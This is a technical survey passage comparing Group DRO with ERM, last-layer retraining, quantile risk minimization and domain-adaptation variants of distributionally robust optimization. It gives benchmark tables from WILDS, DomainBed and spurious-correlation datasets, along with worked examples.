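The same CLIP model can do much better without Group DRO. *Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) adjusts fewer than 4,096 parameters and uses no group labels for training or validation. It reached worst-group accuracies of 86.5% on Waterbirds and 88.4% on CelebA, with averages of about 90% on both. Group DRO with ResNet-50 had reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% and 88.9% using full group labels, so the newer method came close on CelebA without them.

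DFR also works on newer networks. *$A^2$* (2026) applies it to DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.4% for a version with 21 million parameters and 94.0% for one with 86 million. The paper lists these scores beside the older 91.4% for Group DRO on ResNet-50, but both the networks and the training methods differ, so the larger model's higher score is only weak evidence that DFR is the better method.

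For text, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model, than with BERT, and attributes this to general improvements in language models. Group DRO had its clearest lead over balancing on MultiNLI, and a better starting model leaves Group DRO less to correct.

Researchers still use Group DRO as one step among several. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) first trains features that are meant to ignore the background, then fine-tunes the network with Group DRO. It keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs, which makes the method equivalent to balanced sampling during that period, because Group DRO is sensitive early in training to random initialization and noisy examples from rare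 groups.

These scores suggest trying a group-balanced last layer before Group DRO on a large pretrained model, since it takes less compute and reaches similar accuracy. They do not show that Group DRO adds nothing, since that would require training both methods on the same features, with the same group labels and tuning effort.

### What known groups isolate

This design isolates the effect of the training objective when the developer knows the shortcut and has examples that contradict it. The shift also lies inside Group DRO's ambiguity set, and the developer has chosen the right groups, so if Group DRO fails, the cause must be optimization, overfitting or noise.

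In one experiment, Sagawa and colleagues relaxed the assumption about the groups by training on the 64 finer CelebA groups, which use lipstick in place of gender, and measuring accuracy on the original four. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for Group DRO with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. An imprecise attribute can therefore preserve most of the benefit. However, lipstick is closely related to gender in these photographs, so the experiment does not test the case where a developer has overlooked the shortcut completely.

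The design also needs some examples that break the correlation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label in training, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still predict the label when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but it did much worse with cars and trucks. When the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy in all three versions. Group DRO cannot correct for a perfect correlation in its training data, because it has no examples of the missing groups to reweight.

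A high score on these datasets can also come from a peculiarity of the images. On Waterbirds, *$A^2$* reports 94.9% worst-group accuracy for the largest DINOv2 model when each picture is simply cropped to the centre, where the bird usually is. This is higher than any of the Group DRO or DFR scores above. With the small DINOv2 model, centre crops gave 78.7% and random crops 32.4%. Cropping removes much of the misleading background in Waterbirds, but it would not help with a shortcut that overlaps the object, such as gender in a photograph of a face.

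Higher worst-group accuracy also does not prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to the spurious correlation.

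## Tests on domains absent from training

The experiments with known groups tested each model on groups it had seen in training. In 2021 Koh and colleagues also used Group DRO to train models with hospitals or cameras as the groups, then tested them on other hospitals or cameras. They included Group DRO for completeness, because Sagawa and colleagues had developed it for subpopulation shift.

### The WILDS baselines

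For each WILDS dataset, Koh and colleagues chose the hyperparameters that worked best for ERM and reused them for Group DRO. They left Group DRO's own step size at its default of 0.01. When the test domains were new, they stopped training at the epoch with the best score on domains that were in neither the training nor the test data. They ran each method at least three times, with ten runs on Camelyon17 and five on CivilComments. On PovertyMap, they used five splits of the data.

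The table gives the mean test score, with the standard deviation across runs in parentheses. The last column shows whether the two scores are within run-to-run variation, meaning that their one-standard-deviation ranges overlap.

| Dataset | Metric | ERM | Group DRO | Difference | Within variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | −7.1 | No |
| Camelyon17 | Average accuracy | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | −1.9 | Yes |
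| RxRx1 | Average accuracy | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | −6.9 | No |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | −4.8 | No |
| GlobalWheat | Accuracy averaged over imaging sessions | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | −3.3 | Yes |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | +14.0 | No |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | −1.5 | Yes |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | −0.06 | Yes |
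| Amazon | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | −0.5 | Yes |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | −2.0 | No |

(The ERM score on GlobalWheat differs from the 49.6% in the first section because that comparison used a slightly different test set.)

Group DRO leads only on CivilComments, the one dataset with no new domains. It trails on the other nine, clearly on four of them. GlobalWheat is borderline because the two ranges barely overlap.

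Even on CivilComments, most of Group DRO's gain does not require a worst-case objective. IRM scored 66.3%, and CORAL, which penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of a network's features, scored 65.6%. Koh and colleagues attribute both methods' gains to their implementation, which samples comments from rare groups more often. Resampling can therefore provide about 10 points of Group DRO's 14-point gain, as expected from Idrissi and colleagues' results on balanced data.

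IRM and CORAL, which are not DRO methods, also did poorly on new domains. IRM never beat ERM there, and CORAL beat it only on iWildCam, with a macro F1 of 32.8.

The comparison favours ERM, because Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the L2 penalty for ERM alone. On iWildCam, ERM's best setting had no L2 penalty, so early stopping was the main safeguard against fitting every training image. Sagawa and colleagues had found that Group DRO needs strong regularization, so tuning it separately might have raised its scores.

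### The worst training hospital and the new hospital

Camelyon17 shows why loss on the worst training domain can be a poor predictor of loss on a new domain. Group DRO minimizes the largest loss among the three training hospitals, but this does not limit the loss at the fifth hospital, which supplies the test slides.

Group DRO would still help if the training hospital with the highest loss resembled the new one, but a hospital can have a high loss for other reasons, such as small tumours or blurred slides. The fifth hospital's slides look distinctive, and earlier work on similar data found that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. Giving more weight to a hospital with small tumours does not prepare a model for an unfamiliar stain. This explanation is an inference from the objective, as Koh and colleagues do not report which hospital received the most weight.

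Group DRO also had little imbalance between the training hospitals to correct. Piratla and colleagues report that the largest training group is 2.5 times the size of the smallest in Camelyon17, 5.9 times in PovertyMap and 16 times in FMoW. Group DRO does not improve on ERM on any of these three datasets, but it does on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, where the ratios range from 44 to 75. The first three datasets also test on new domains while the other four do not, which could explain the pattern by itself. PovertyMap allows a partial check because it also has test data from countries seen in training. On that data, the correlation was 0.54 for Group DRO and 0.57 for ERM, so Group DRO did not help even without new countries, although the scores varied widely between runs.

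Koh and colleagues' scores for the two methods on Camelyon17 are close at all the hospitals.

| Source of the tissue patches | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 93.2% (5.2) | 93.7% (5.2) |
| The fourth hospital, used for validation | 84.9% (3.1) | 85.5% (2.2) |
| The fifth hospital, used for testing | 70.3% (6.4) | 68.4% (7.3) |

With standard deviations this large, each method would need about 100 runs for a difference of 1.9 points to be twice its standard error. The runs differ only in their random seeds. Some models do well at every hospital, but training and validation scores are not a reliable way to identify them.

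A small amount of data from the new hospital helped much more than a change of objective. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. They also cite work showing that randomly changing the colours of the training images closed the gap between hospitals on a variant of the dataset. The extra slide and the colour changes both give the model examples of unfamiliar stains, whereas Group DRO can only reweight those already in the training set.

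### Noisy and difficult domains

On iWildCam, Group DRO had higher average accuracy than ERM on new cameras (72.7% versus 71.6%), but its macro F1 was 7.1 points lower. The lower F1 must come mostly from rare species, since macro F1 counts every species equally. The groups in this experiment are cameras, so the objective gives more weight to a rare species only if it appears at a camera with a high loss.

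A camera's loss can stay high because its pictures are dark or its labels are wrong. More training cannot correct wrong labels, but Group DRO keeps raising the camera's weight as long as its loss is higher than the other cameras' losses.

The uneven number of images per camera adds to the difficulty. Cameras have between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194, but Group DRO samples every camera equally often. The training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras, so an epoch with that many draws takes about 534 images from each. At a camera with 194 images, each image is drawn nearly three times per epoch on average, while at a camera with 8,494, only about 6% of the images are used. Equal sampling is probably not the whole explanation, because Koh and colleagues also sampled cameras equally for CORAL, which slightly outperformed ERM.

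Piratla and colleagues used small experiments to isolate the effect of noise and difficulty. In the flipped-label experiment described earlier, Group DRO trained only on the noisy group. When they repeated it with handwritten digits and a larger network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% for Group DRO and 88.8% for common gradient descent (CGD), their method, which favours groups that help the others.

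In another experiment, every label was correct, but the boundary between the two classes differed across three groups, rotating by 30 degrees from each group to the next. The groups had 499, 499 and 2 training examples. The second group's boundary is the best compromise for all three. To approach this boundary, Group DRO split its weight equally between the first and third groups, so two examples received half the weight. CGD trained mostly on the second group and reached a worst-group test loss of 0.59, compared with 0.77 for Group DRO. In a version with rotated digits, worst-group accuracy was 85.0% for CGD and 80.6% for Group DRO.

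On WILDS, CGD scored 69.1% on CivilComments, close to Group DRO. On the three datasets with new domains, it scored close to ERM, with 69.4% on Camelyon17, 32.0% on FMoW and a correlation of 0.43 on PovertyMap. It beat Group DRO on all three, but by margins within the variation between runs. The ERM and Group DRO scores in the CGD paper match those of Koh and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence that Group DRO trails ERM.

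### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave Group DRO the tuning that it lacked on WILDS. Their 2020 testbed, DomainBed, compares nine training methods on seven image datasets as follows:

1. Hold out one domain for testing and train on the rest. Repeat with each domain in turn.
2. Split every domain into 80% for training or final testing and 20% for choosing hyperparameters.
3. For each method and test domain, train models with 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, and choose one by each of the three validation rules described in the first section.
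4. Average the accuracy over the test domains.
5. Repeat the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits.

The experiments required training 45,900 neural networks. The repetitions capture chance variation in the hyperparameter search, which repeated runs at fixed settings leave out. The table shows accuracy, plus or minus the standard error, with validation on the training domains. Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle in each domain.

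| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 ± 0.1 | 52.0 ± 0.1 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 ± 0.0 | 98.1 ± 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 0.6 |
| PACS | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 84.1 ± 0.4 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.9 ± 0.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 ± 0.4 | 47.0 ± 0.3 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 33.7 ± 0.2 |
| Average | 67.0 | 65.5 |

DomainNet accounts for three quarters of the gap in the average. On the other datasets the two methods are nearly equal, except on PACS, where Group DRO is 1.6 points lower. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not explain the DomainNet result. One possible reason is that DomainNet includes quick drawings, which have far less detail than photographs. If their loss stays high when they are among the training domains, Group DRO puts much of the training weight on them, leaving less for the other styles.

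Group DRO also had a lower average than ERM under the other two validation rules. It averaged 61.8% against ERM's 63.8% when each training domain was withheld in turn, and 68.4% against 68.9% with validation on the test domain. Less thorough tuning is therefore unlikely to be the only reason it did poorly on WILDS. But no other method did much better. With validation on the training domains, CORAL had the highest average, 67.2%, only 0.2 points above ERM.

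TerraIncognita and iWildCam both use camera traps as domains, but Group DRO nearly matched ERM on TerraIncognita and fell well behind it on iWildCam. The benchmarks differ in metric, number of cameras and tuning, so the scores do not show which difference caused the gap.

### Validation for unseen domains

The disagreement between DomainBed and WILDS over validation data, described in the first section, depends heavily on Colored MNIST. For ERM, validating on withheld domains instead of the training domains lowered DomainBed's average by 3.2 points, mostly because accuracy on Colored MNIST fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. Without that dataset, the average drops by 0.8 points for ERM and 1.0 for Group DRO.

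Colored MNIST has three domains, so holding out one for testing and another for validation leaves only one for training. Group DRO with a single group is the same as ERM, and no method can detect from one domain that the relation between colour and label varies. Withholding a validation domain therefore evaluates hyperparameters under conditions unlike those of the final training run, which uses both non-test domains.

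Koh and colleagues validated on extra domains, so their rule removes no data from the training set. They compared this rule with validation on the training domains for ERM on six datasets. Standard deviations are again in parentheses.

| Test score of ERM | Validation on training domains | Validation on separate domains |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
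| FMoW | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

Validating on separate domains did at least as well in every comparison, but the three gains are within the variation between runs, so neither benchmark's results disprove the other's. A developer with hundreds of cameras can set aside 32 of them for validation, as WILDS does, and lose little variety in the training data. With only four image styles, setting one aside would remove a large part of that variety, so validating on the training domains is safer.

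Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the two rules also rest on different assumptions. Validation on the training domains assumes that the test data will resemble the training data. Withholding domains assumes that the training and test domains are random draws from one larger population, and that the developer wants good average performance over that population.

### A high quantile in place of the worst domain

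The idea of a population of domains also suggests a different objective. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that training for the average domain gives too little protection, while training for the worst one guards against domains that will hardly ever occur. They ask instead for a model that performs well on a new domain with a chosen probability α:

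$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_d\big[R_d(\theta)\le t\big]\ge\alpha$$

Here d is a random domain from the population and R_d is the model's expected loss on it. The smallest possible t is the α-quantile of the losses. At α = 50% the objective is the loss on the median domain, and at 100% it is the worst case. (This α runs in the opposite direction from the α of CVaR, where a smaller value means more protection.)

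The developer sees only the training domains, so the practical algorithm, empirical quantile risk minimization (EQRM), has to estimate the quantile. At each step, it computes the loss on every training domain, fits a smooth distribution to these losses, and adjusts the model to lower the distribution's α-quantile. The distribution extends beyond the largest training loss, which allows for new domains with higher losses than any training domain.

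Under a normal distribution, the estimated quantile of the domain losses is μ + z_α s, where μ and s are their mean and standard deviation, and z_α is 0 at 50%, 1.28 at 90% and 2.33 at 99%. The table shows how much weight each domain's loss gets in the next training step when five equally large domains have losses of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10.

| Domain's loss | ERM | Group DRO | EQRM, α = 90% | EQRM, α = 99% |
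|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Value of the objective | 4.4 | 10 | 9.1 | 12.9 |

At a high α, EQRM's objective can exceed the worst training loss, and it gives some domains negative weight, which no mixture of the training domains can do. A negative weight means that the objective falls when the loss on an easy domain rises. EQRM is therefore not just a milder form of Group DRO. As α approaches 100%, it favours models whose loss is the same on every domain. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, for linear models and under further conditions, such a model relies only on the causes of the label.

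Colored MNIST shows the difference from Group DRO. In Eastwood and colleagues' version, colour predicts the label correctly for 80% of the digits in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. The shape of the digit predicts it correctly for 75% in all three. Consider two simple classifiers, and count errors as the loss:

| | Error in training domain 1 | Error in training domain 2 | Error in test domain |
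|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Shape only | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Group DRO selects colour because colour's worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for shape. EQRM with a normal distribution scores colour at 15 + 7.07z_α and shape at 25, where z_α is the α-quantile of the standard normal. It therefore switches to shape once α exceeds about 92%.

The experiments with neural networks agree with this calculation. After a short initial period of ERM training, EQRM reached a test accuracy of 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on greyscale digits. Group DRO reached 29.0% and ERM 27.9%. Without the initial period, EQRM reached only 53.4%. IRM and a related method, VREx, gained about as much from the initial period and reached similar accuracy to EQRM, at 69.7% and 71.6%. The developer must also know to choose a high α for EQRM, because validation on the training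 domains would favour a model that relies on colour. Eastwood and colleagues found that α = 50% gave the lowest loss on the worst training domain.

iWildCam is a better test of the quantile idea, because it has 243 training cameras and 48 test cameras. The table gives the loss on the test cameras, where lower is better.

| Method | Mean | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
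| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 50% | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 90% | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 99% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst new camera, the kind of case it is meant to protect against. EQRM did better than both throughout this table. However, the worst-camera column depends on a single camera, and Eastwood and colleagues do not report the variation between runs. The effect of α is uneven. With α at 25%, the mean loss was 2.03, the highest of any method tested, and with α at 75%, the loss on the worst camera was 5.45, above ERM's.

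EQRM also had a lower average loss than ERM, which is surprising because ERM minimizes average training loss. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test domains in WILDS are harder than the training domains. The second explanation fits iWildCam poorly, because Koh and colleagues randomly assigned its cameras to the training and test sets. Part of the difference could also arise because ERM weights cameras by their number of images, while the mean in the table appears to weight them equally.

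On OGB-MolPCBA, EQRM at α = 99% had a slightly higher average loss than ERM (0.053 versus 0.051) but a lower loss on the worst molecular scaffold (7.16 versus 16.04). Scaffolds have only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst-scaffold loss may reflect a few unusual molecules.

With few training domains, α can't be read literally, because the 90th percentile of three losses, for example, depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve. Eastwood and colleagues also ran EQRM on five DomainBed datasets, which have three to five training domains each. EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ERM, 60.7% for Group DRO and 64.6% for CORAL. Camelyon17 would pose a second problem for interpreting α, because Koh and colleagues did not pick its test hospital at random.

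### Familiar domains, new domains and better networks

Performance on familiar domains often predicts performance on new ones. Miller and colleagues (2021) called this pattern "accuracy on the line", because across many models the two scores lie close to a straight line when plotted on a suitable scale. They found it on iWildCam and FMoW, among other datasets, but it was much weaker on Camelyon17. Where the pattern holds, a method makes a model more robust only if the model then does better on new domains than its score on familiar ones would predict.

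Koh and colleagues' results on iWildCam suggest that Group DRO does not do this.

| Macro F1 on iWildCam | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.0 | 31.0 | 66% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 75% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 64% |
| IRM | 22.4 | 15.1 | 67% |

Group DRO performed worse than ERM on both familiar and new cameras. It kept about the same share of its score on new cameras as ERM did, so its lower performance on familiar cameras did not come with greater robustness. Only CORAL kept a clearly larger share.

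On Camelyon17, higher accuracy on the training hospitals can accompany lower accuracy on the new hospital. When Koh and colleagues chose ERM's hyperparameters using the training hospitals, accuracy was 98.7% on those hospitals and 65.8% on the fifth, which was the new one. When they used the fourth hospital to choose them instead, accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals and 70.3% on the fifth.

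Where the line does hold, a generally better network should also do better on new domains. DomainBed gave an early sign of this. Its ERM baseline scored 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, while the best published results of specialized methods were 84.5% and 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger pretrained network (ResNet-50 instead of the usual ResNet-18), stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. They did not measure these factors separately, and the specialized methods might have gained from the same changes.

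A high score with a newer network is evidence for DRO only if the same network scores lower with ERM. The Camelyon17 leaderboard partly addresses this by ranking models trained from scratch, without colour augmentation, separately from those that use pretraining or methods designed for stains. Newer scores on WILDS can be compared directly with the 2021 baselines, but those baselines use networks such as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, so they don't show whether Group DRO would help or hurt a current pretrained model.

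These experiments also use archived data and do not measure how a DRO-trained model performs in actual use at a hospital or in a wildlife survey. Even a test at one new hospital can be misleading. ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, although neither had supplied training data. Part of this gap arises because Koh and colleagues used the score at the fourth hospital to decide when to stop training.

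## Domain adaptation with data from the target

A hospital that wants to use a tumour model usually has slides of its own, even if no pathologist has labelled them yet. The developer can use these unlabelled target data to estimate the distribution of the inputs, Q(X), but not the relation of label to input, Q(Y|X), so the DRO ambiguity set only has to cover what is still unknown. A few labelled target examples help narrow down Q(Y|X) too.

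Models A and B from the first section show how target data can shrink an ambiguity set. Group DRO selects B (5% error on the large group, 10% on the small one), although A (2% and 40%) is better when the small group makes up less than about 9% of the target. Suppose that group membership can be determined from the inputs, that the error rates are the same on the target, and that the developer limits the ambiguity set to small-group shares inside a 95% confidence interval.

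| Unlabelled target records | From the small group | Plausible share | Worst-case error of A | Worst-case error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 24.9% | 11.5% | 6.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

B is still better in the worst case with 20 records, but A is better with 400, so the developer no longer sacrifices performance to guard against populations that the data have ruled out.

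### Unstable weights and robust classification

The classical way to use unlabelled target data is importance weighting. Each source example gets the weight q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the input densities in the source and the target, and training minimizes the weighted average loss. Under a pure X-shift, this average is an unbiased estimate of the target loss, but it can be very noisy. Suppose one kind of input makes up 20% of the target and 0.1% of the source. In a source sample of 1,000 with one such example, that example has a weight of 200 and accounts for a fifth of the total weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², falls from 1,000 to about 25. In practice the developer also has to estimate the densities, and the estimates are worst where the source has few examples.

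Anqi Liu and Brian Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, replaced the weighted average with a game. The opponent picks the probability of each label at every target input and tries to maximize the classifier's log loss. It must, however, reproduce certain averages that the developer measured on the labelled source data, such as the average of each feature within each class. Without that constraint, the opponent would make every label a coin toss. The constraint has little force at inputs that are rare in the source, because they hardly affect the source averages. The solution is

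$$\hat P(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

where φ holds the features and θ their coefficients. The density ratio appears upside down compared with importance weighting, and it scales the confidence of the prediction. With two classes and a score difference θ·φ of 2, the classifier gives the likelier class a probability of 88% where the densities are equal, 55% where the input is ten times rarer in the source, and 50.2% for the input in the example above. The coefficients θ come from matching averages over the source data, so no single example gets a weight of 200 during training.

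The method still needs an estimate of the density ratio, and it assumes that the relation between input and label is the same in the source and target domains. It also suits low-dimensional data better than images, because two collections of photographs may barely overlap as distributions over pixels. The classifier would then be close to guessing at random on nearly every target image.

### The worst case over several sources

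A developer with labelled data from several sources can relax the assumption that the relation between input and label never changes. If that relation differs among five hospitals, it may also differ at a sixth, and the developer can use the variation among the five to estimate roughly how much.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) developed this approach for regression in *Maximin Effects in Inhomogeneous Large-Scale Data*. Take one input x with mean zero and variance 1, and let the label in source k be β_k x plus noise. Compared with predicting zero every time, a model with coefficient b lowers the mean squared error by

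$$\beta_k^2-(\beta_k-b)^2=2\beta_k b-b^2$$

This is the variance that the model explains, and the maximin coefficient is the b that maximizes its smallest value across the sources. If the source effects are 2 and 1, the source with effect 1 is the worst case for any positive b, and its explained variance, 2b − b², peaks at b = 1. If the effects are 2 and −1, any nonzero b makes predictions worse than b = 0 in one of the sources, so the best choice is b = 0. The method keeps the part of the effect that the sources share and sets the coefficient to zero when their effects have opposite signs. With several inputs, the solution is the mixture of the source effects whose predictions have the smallest variance.

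The noise cancels out of the formula, so a source with noisy labels does not dominate the objective merely because its loss is high. Such a source did dominate in the Group DRO experiments with flipped labels.

Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, carried the idea over to classification. With K sources, their objective is

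$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q_X}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_k(Y\mid x)}\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

where the weights β_k are non-negative and sum to one. Ordinary Group DRO mixes whole source distributions, inputs included. If one hospital has unusually blurred slides, Group DRO may spend most of its effort on them, even when the target's slides are sharp. Conditional Group DRO takes its inputs from the target and mixes only the relations of label to input, so blurred slides matter only as far as the target has them.

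With cross-entropy loss, optimizing for the worst case again produces cautious predictions. Suppose a classifier can predict any probability for a given kind of input. If the probability of a tumour for that input is 90% in one source and 70% in another, the robust prediction is 70%. If the probabilities are 90% and 30%, the robust prediction is 50%, because some mixture of the two sources makes both labels equally likely.

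Guo and colleagues solve the game with Mirror Prox, an algorithm that uses a look-ahead gradient to keep the two players' updates from cycling. They also correct the estimated risk for the bias from first estimating the source relations. Their main subject is statistical inference, which is difficult here for two reasons. When the sources are nearly alike, many sets of weights are almost equally bad for the model, so the estimated weights are unstable. When one source differs sharply from the others, it may get all the weight, which puts the weights on the boundary of their allowed range, where the usual approximations for confidence intervals fail. The one-coefficient case with effects 2 and 1 is an example of the second problem, since the source with effect 1 gets all the weight.

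### Source mixtures with a Wasserstein ball

When target inputs are scarce, the developer is unsure about Q(X) as well. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, therefore let the inputs move too. Their ambiguity set has two radii. One limits how far each target input may move in the network's feature space, and the other limits how far the source weights may stray from equal weights. Training works as follows:

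1. Train a network on all the source data and remove its last layer, which leaves a feature map.
2. Fit a separate classifier to the features of each source.
3. For each target image, average the predictions of these classifiers with weights β. The average serves as a soft label.
4. Move the image's features in the direction that raises the loss, but no further than the first radius.
5. Raise the weights of the sources whose labels give the highest loss, and bring the weights back within the second radius.
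6. Update the final classifier to lower the loss on the moved features, and repeat from step 3.

The method is designed for several sources, but all of its experiments use only one. Kim and colleagues draw ten random subsamples from that source, each a fifth of its size, and treat them as ten sources.

The first experiment adapts classifiers between three digit datasets: MNIST (handwritten), USPS (from postal envelopes) and SVHN (house numbers from Google Street View). The target data consist of either 100 or 10 unlabelled images per class. The seven baselines are adaptation methods. They include CORAL and DANN, which make source and target features similar, and ATDOC, which trains on guessed labels. The source classifiers in step 2 can also come from an adaptation method, and the best results used one called STAR. The table shows test accuracy.

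| Task | Target images per class | ERM, source only | Best baseline | Kim and colleagues, with STAR | The same, tuned without target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN to MNIST | 100 | 59.6% | 83.3% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 10 | 59.6% | 66.8% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| MNIST to USPS | 100 | 63.4% | 91.1% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| MNIST to USPS | 10 | 63.4% | 85.4% | 91.2% | 90.5% |
| USPS to MNIST | 100 | 60.4% | 96.1% | 97.3% | 96.6% |
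| USPS to MNIST | 10 | 60.4% | 87.0% | 93.0% | 87.6% |

Kim and colleagues used 10 labelled target images per class to choose the settings of every method, including the baselines. In half of the rows, the developer therefore has as many labelled target images for tuning as unlabelled ones for training, and could have trained on the labelled images instead. The last column avoids this problem because it gives the method's results with settings chosen by cross-validation on the source data. These results are still better than the best baseline in every row, although by less than a point on USPS to MNIST. The versions without STAR are weaker. On USPS to MNIST with 100 images per class, they reached 90.3% and 91.5%, compared with 96.1% for the best baseline, so the paper's claim that its method is consistently best holds only for the version with STAR.

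The second experiment uses an unusual split of Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST, with the three larger groups in each dataset as the source and only the smallest group, such as waterbirds on land, as the target. The target has 56 unlabelled training images on Waterbirds, 1,387 on CelebA and 2,998 on Colored MNIST.

| Accuracy on the target group | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
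| ERM, source only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Best adaptation baseline | 59.0% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| Group DRO, source only | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| The same, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO with labelled target images | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

On the first two datasets, the method comes close to Group DRO with target labels while using those labels only for tuning. However, every image in a target group has the same label, so a model that always predicted "waterbird" would score 100% on the Waterbirds target. The final classifier trains only on target images (56 waterbirds in this case), so it could come to predict "waterbird" too often. Ruling this out would require reporting accuracy on the other three groups as well.

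The ambiguity set itself is also unlikely to explain the gain on Waterbirds. A random fifth of the source has about 950 images, of which about 37 are landbirds on water, and that number would rarely fall outside the range from 25 to 50 by chance. The ten "sources" therefore have nearly the same composition, and mixing them adds little variety. On Colored MNIST, every green digit in the source is a 1, while every digit in the target is a green 0. All ten source classifiers can therefore learn that green means 1, and if they do, no mixture of them will give the correct label on the target.

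### Two anchors

Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026), in *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, return to a single source and the problem of unstable weights. Their ambiguity set is the intersection of two divergence balls. The first is centred on the source distribution, and the second on a distribution that combines the target's inputs with the source's conditional distribution of labels given inputs. This second centre would be the target distribution under a pure X-shift, and the ball's radius allows for a Y|X-shift. Earlier researchers also intersected two regions, for example around the source and target means and covariances in linear regression, but Kepplinger and Vidyashankar work with full joint distributions.

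The worst-case distribution weights each source example according to its loss and the density ratio u = q(x)/p(x). Leaving the loss aside, a parameter α sets the balance between the two balls' centres, the source and target distributions. The weights are all equal at α = 0 and approach u as α approaches 1. For values of α in between, how the weights grow with u depends on the divergences that define the balls. With KL for both balls, the weight is u^α. With the squared Hellinger distance for both, which compares the square roots of densities, it is (1 − α + α√u)². The third version uses KL around the source and Hellinger around the target, and its weight grows like u/(log u)² for large u.

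The example with one rare input shows the effect at α = 0.5.

| Weights | Weight of the rare example, relative to u = 1 | Effective sample size out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full density ratio | 200 | 25 |
| KL and KL | 14 | 825 |
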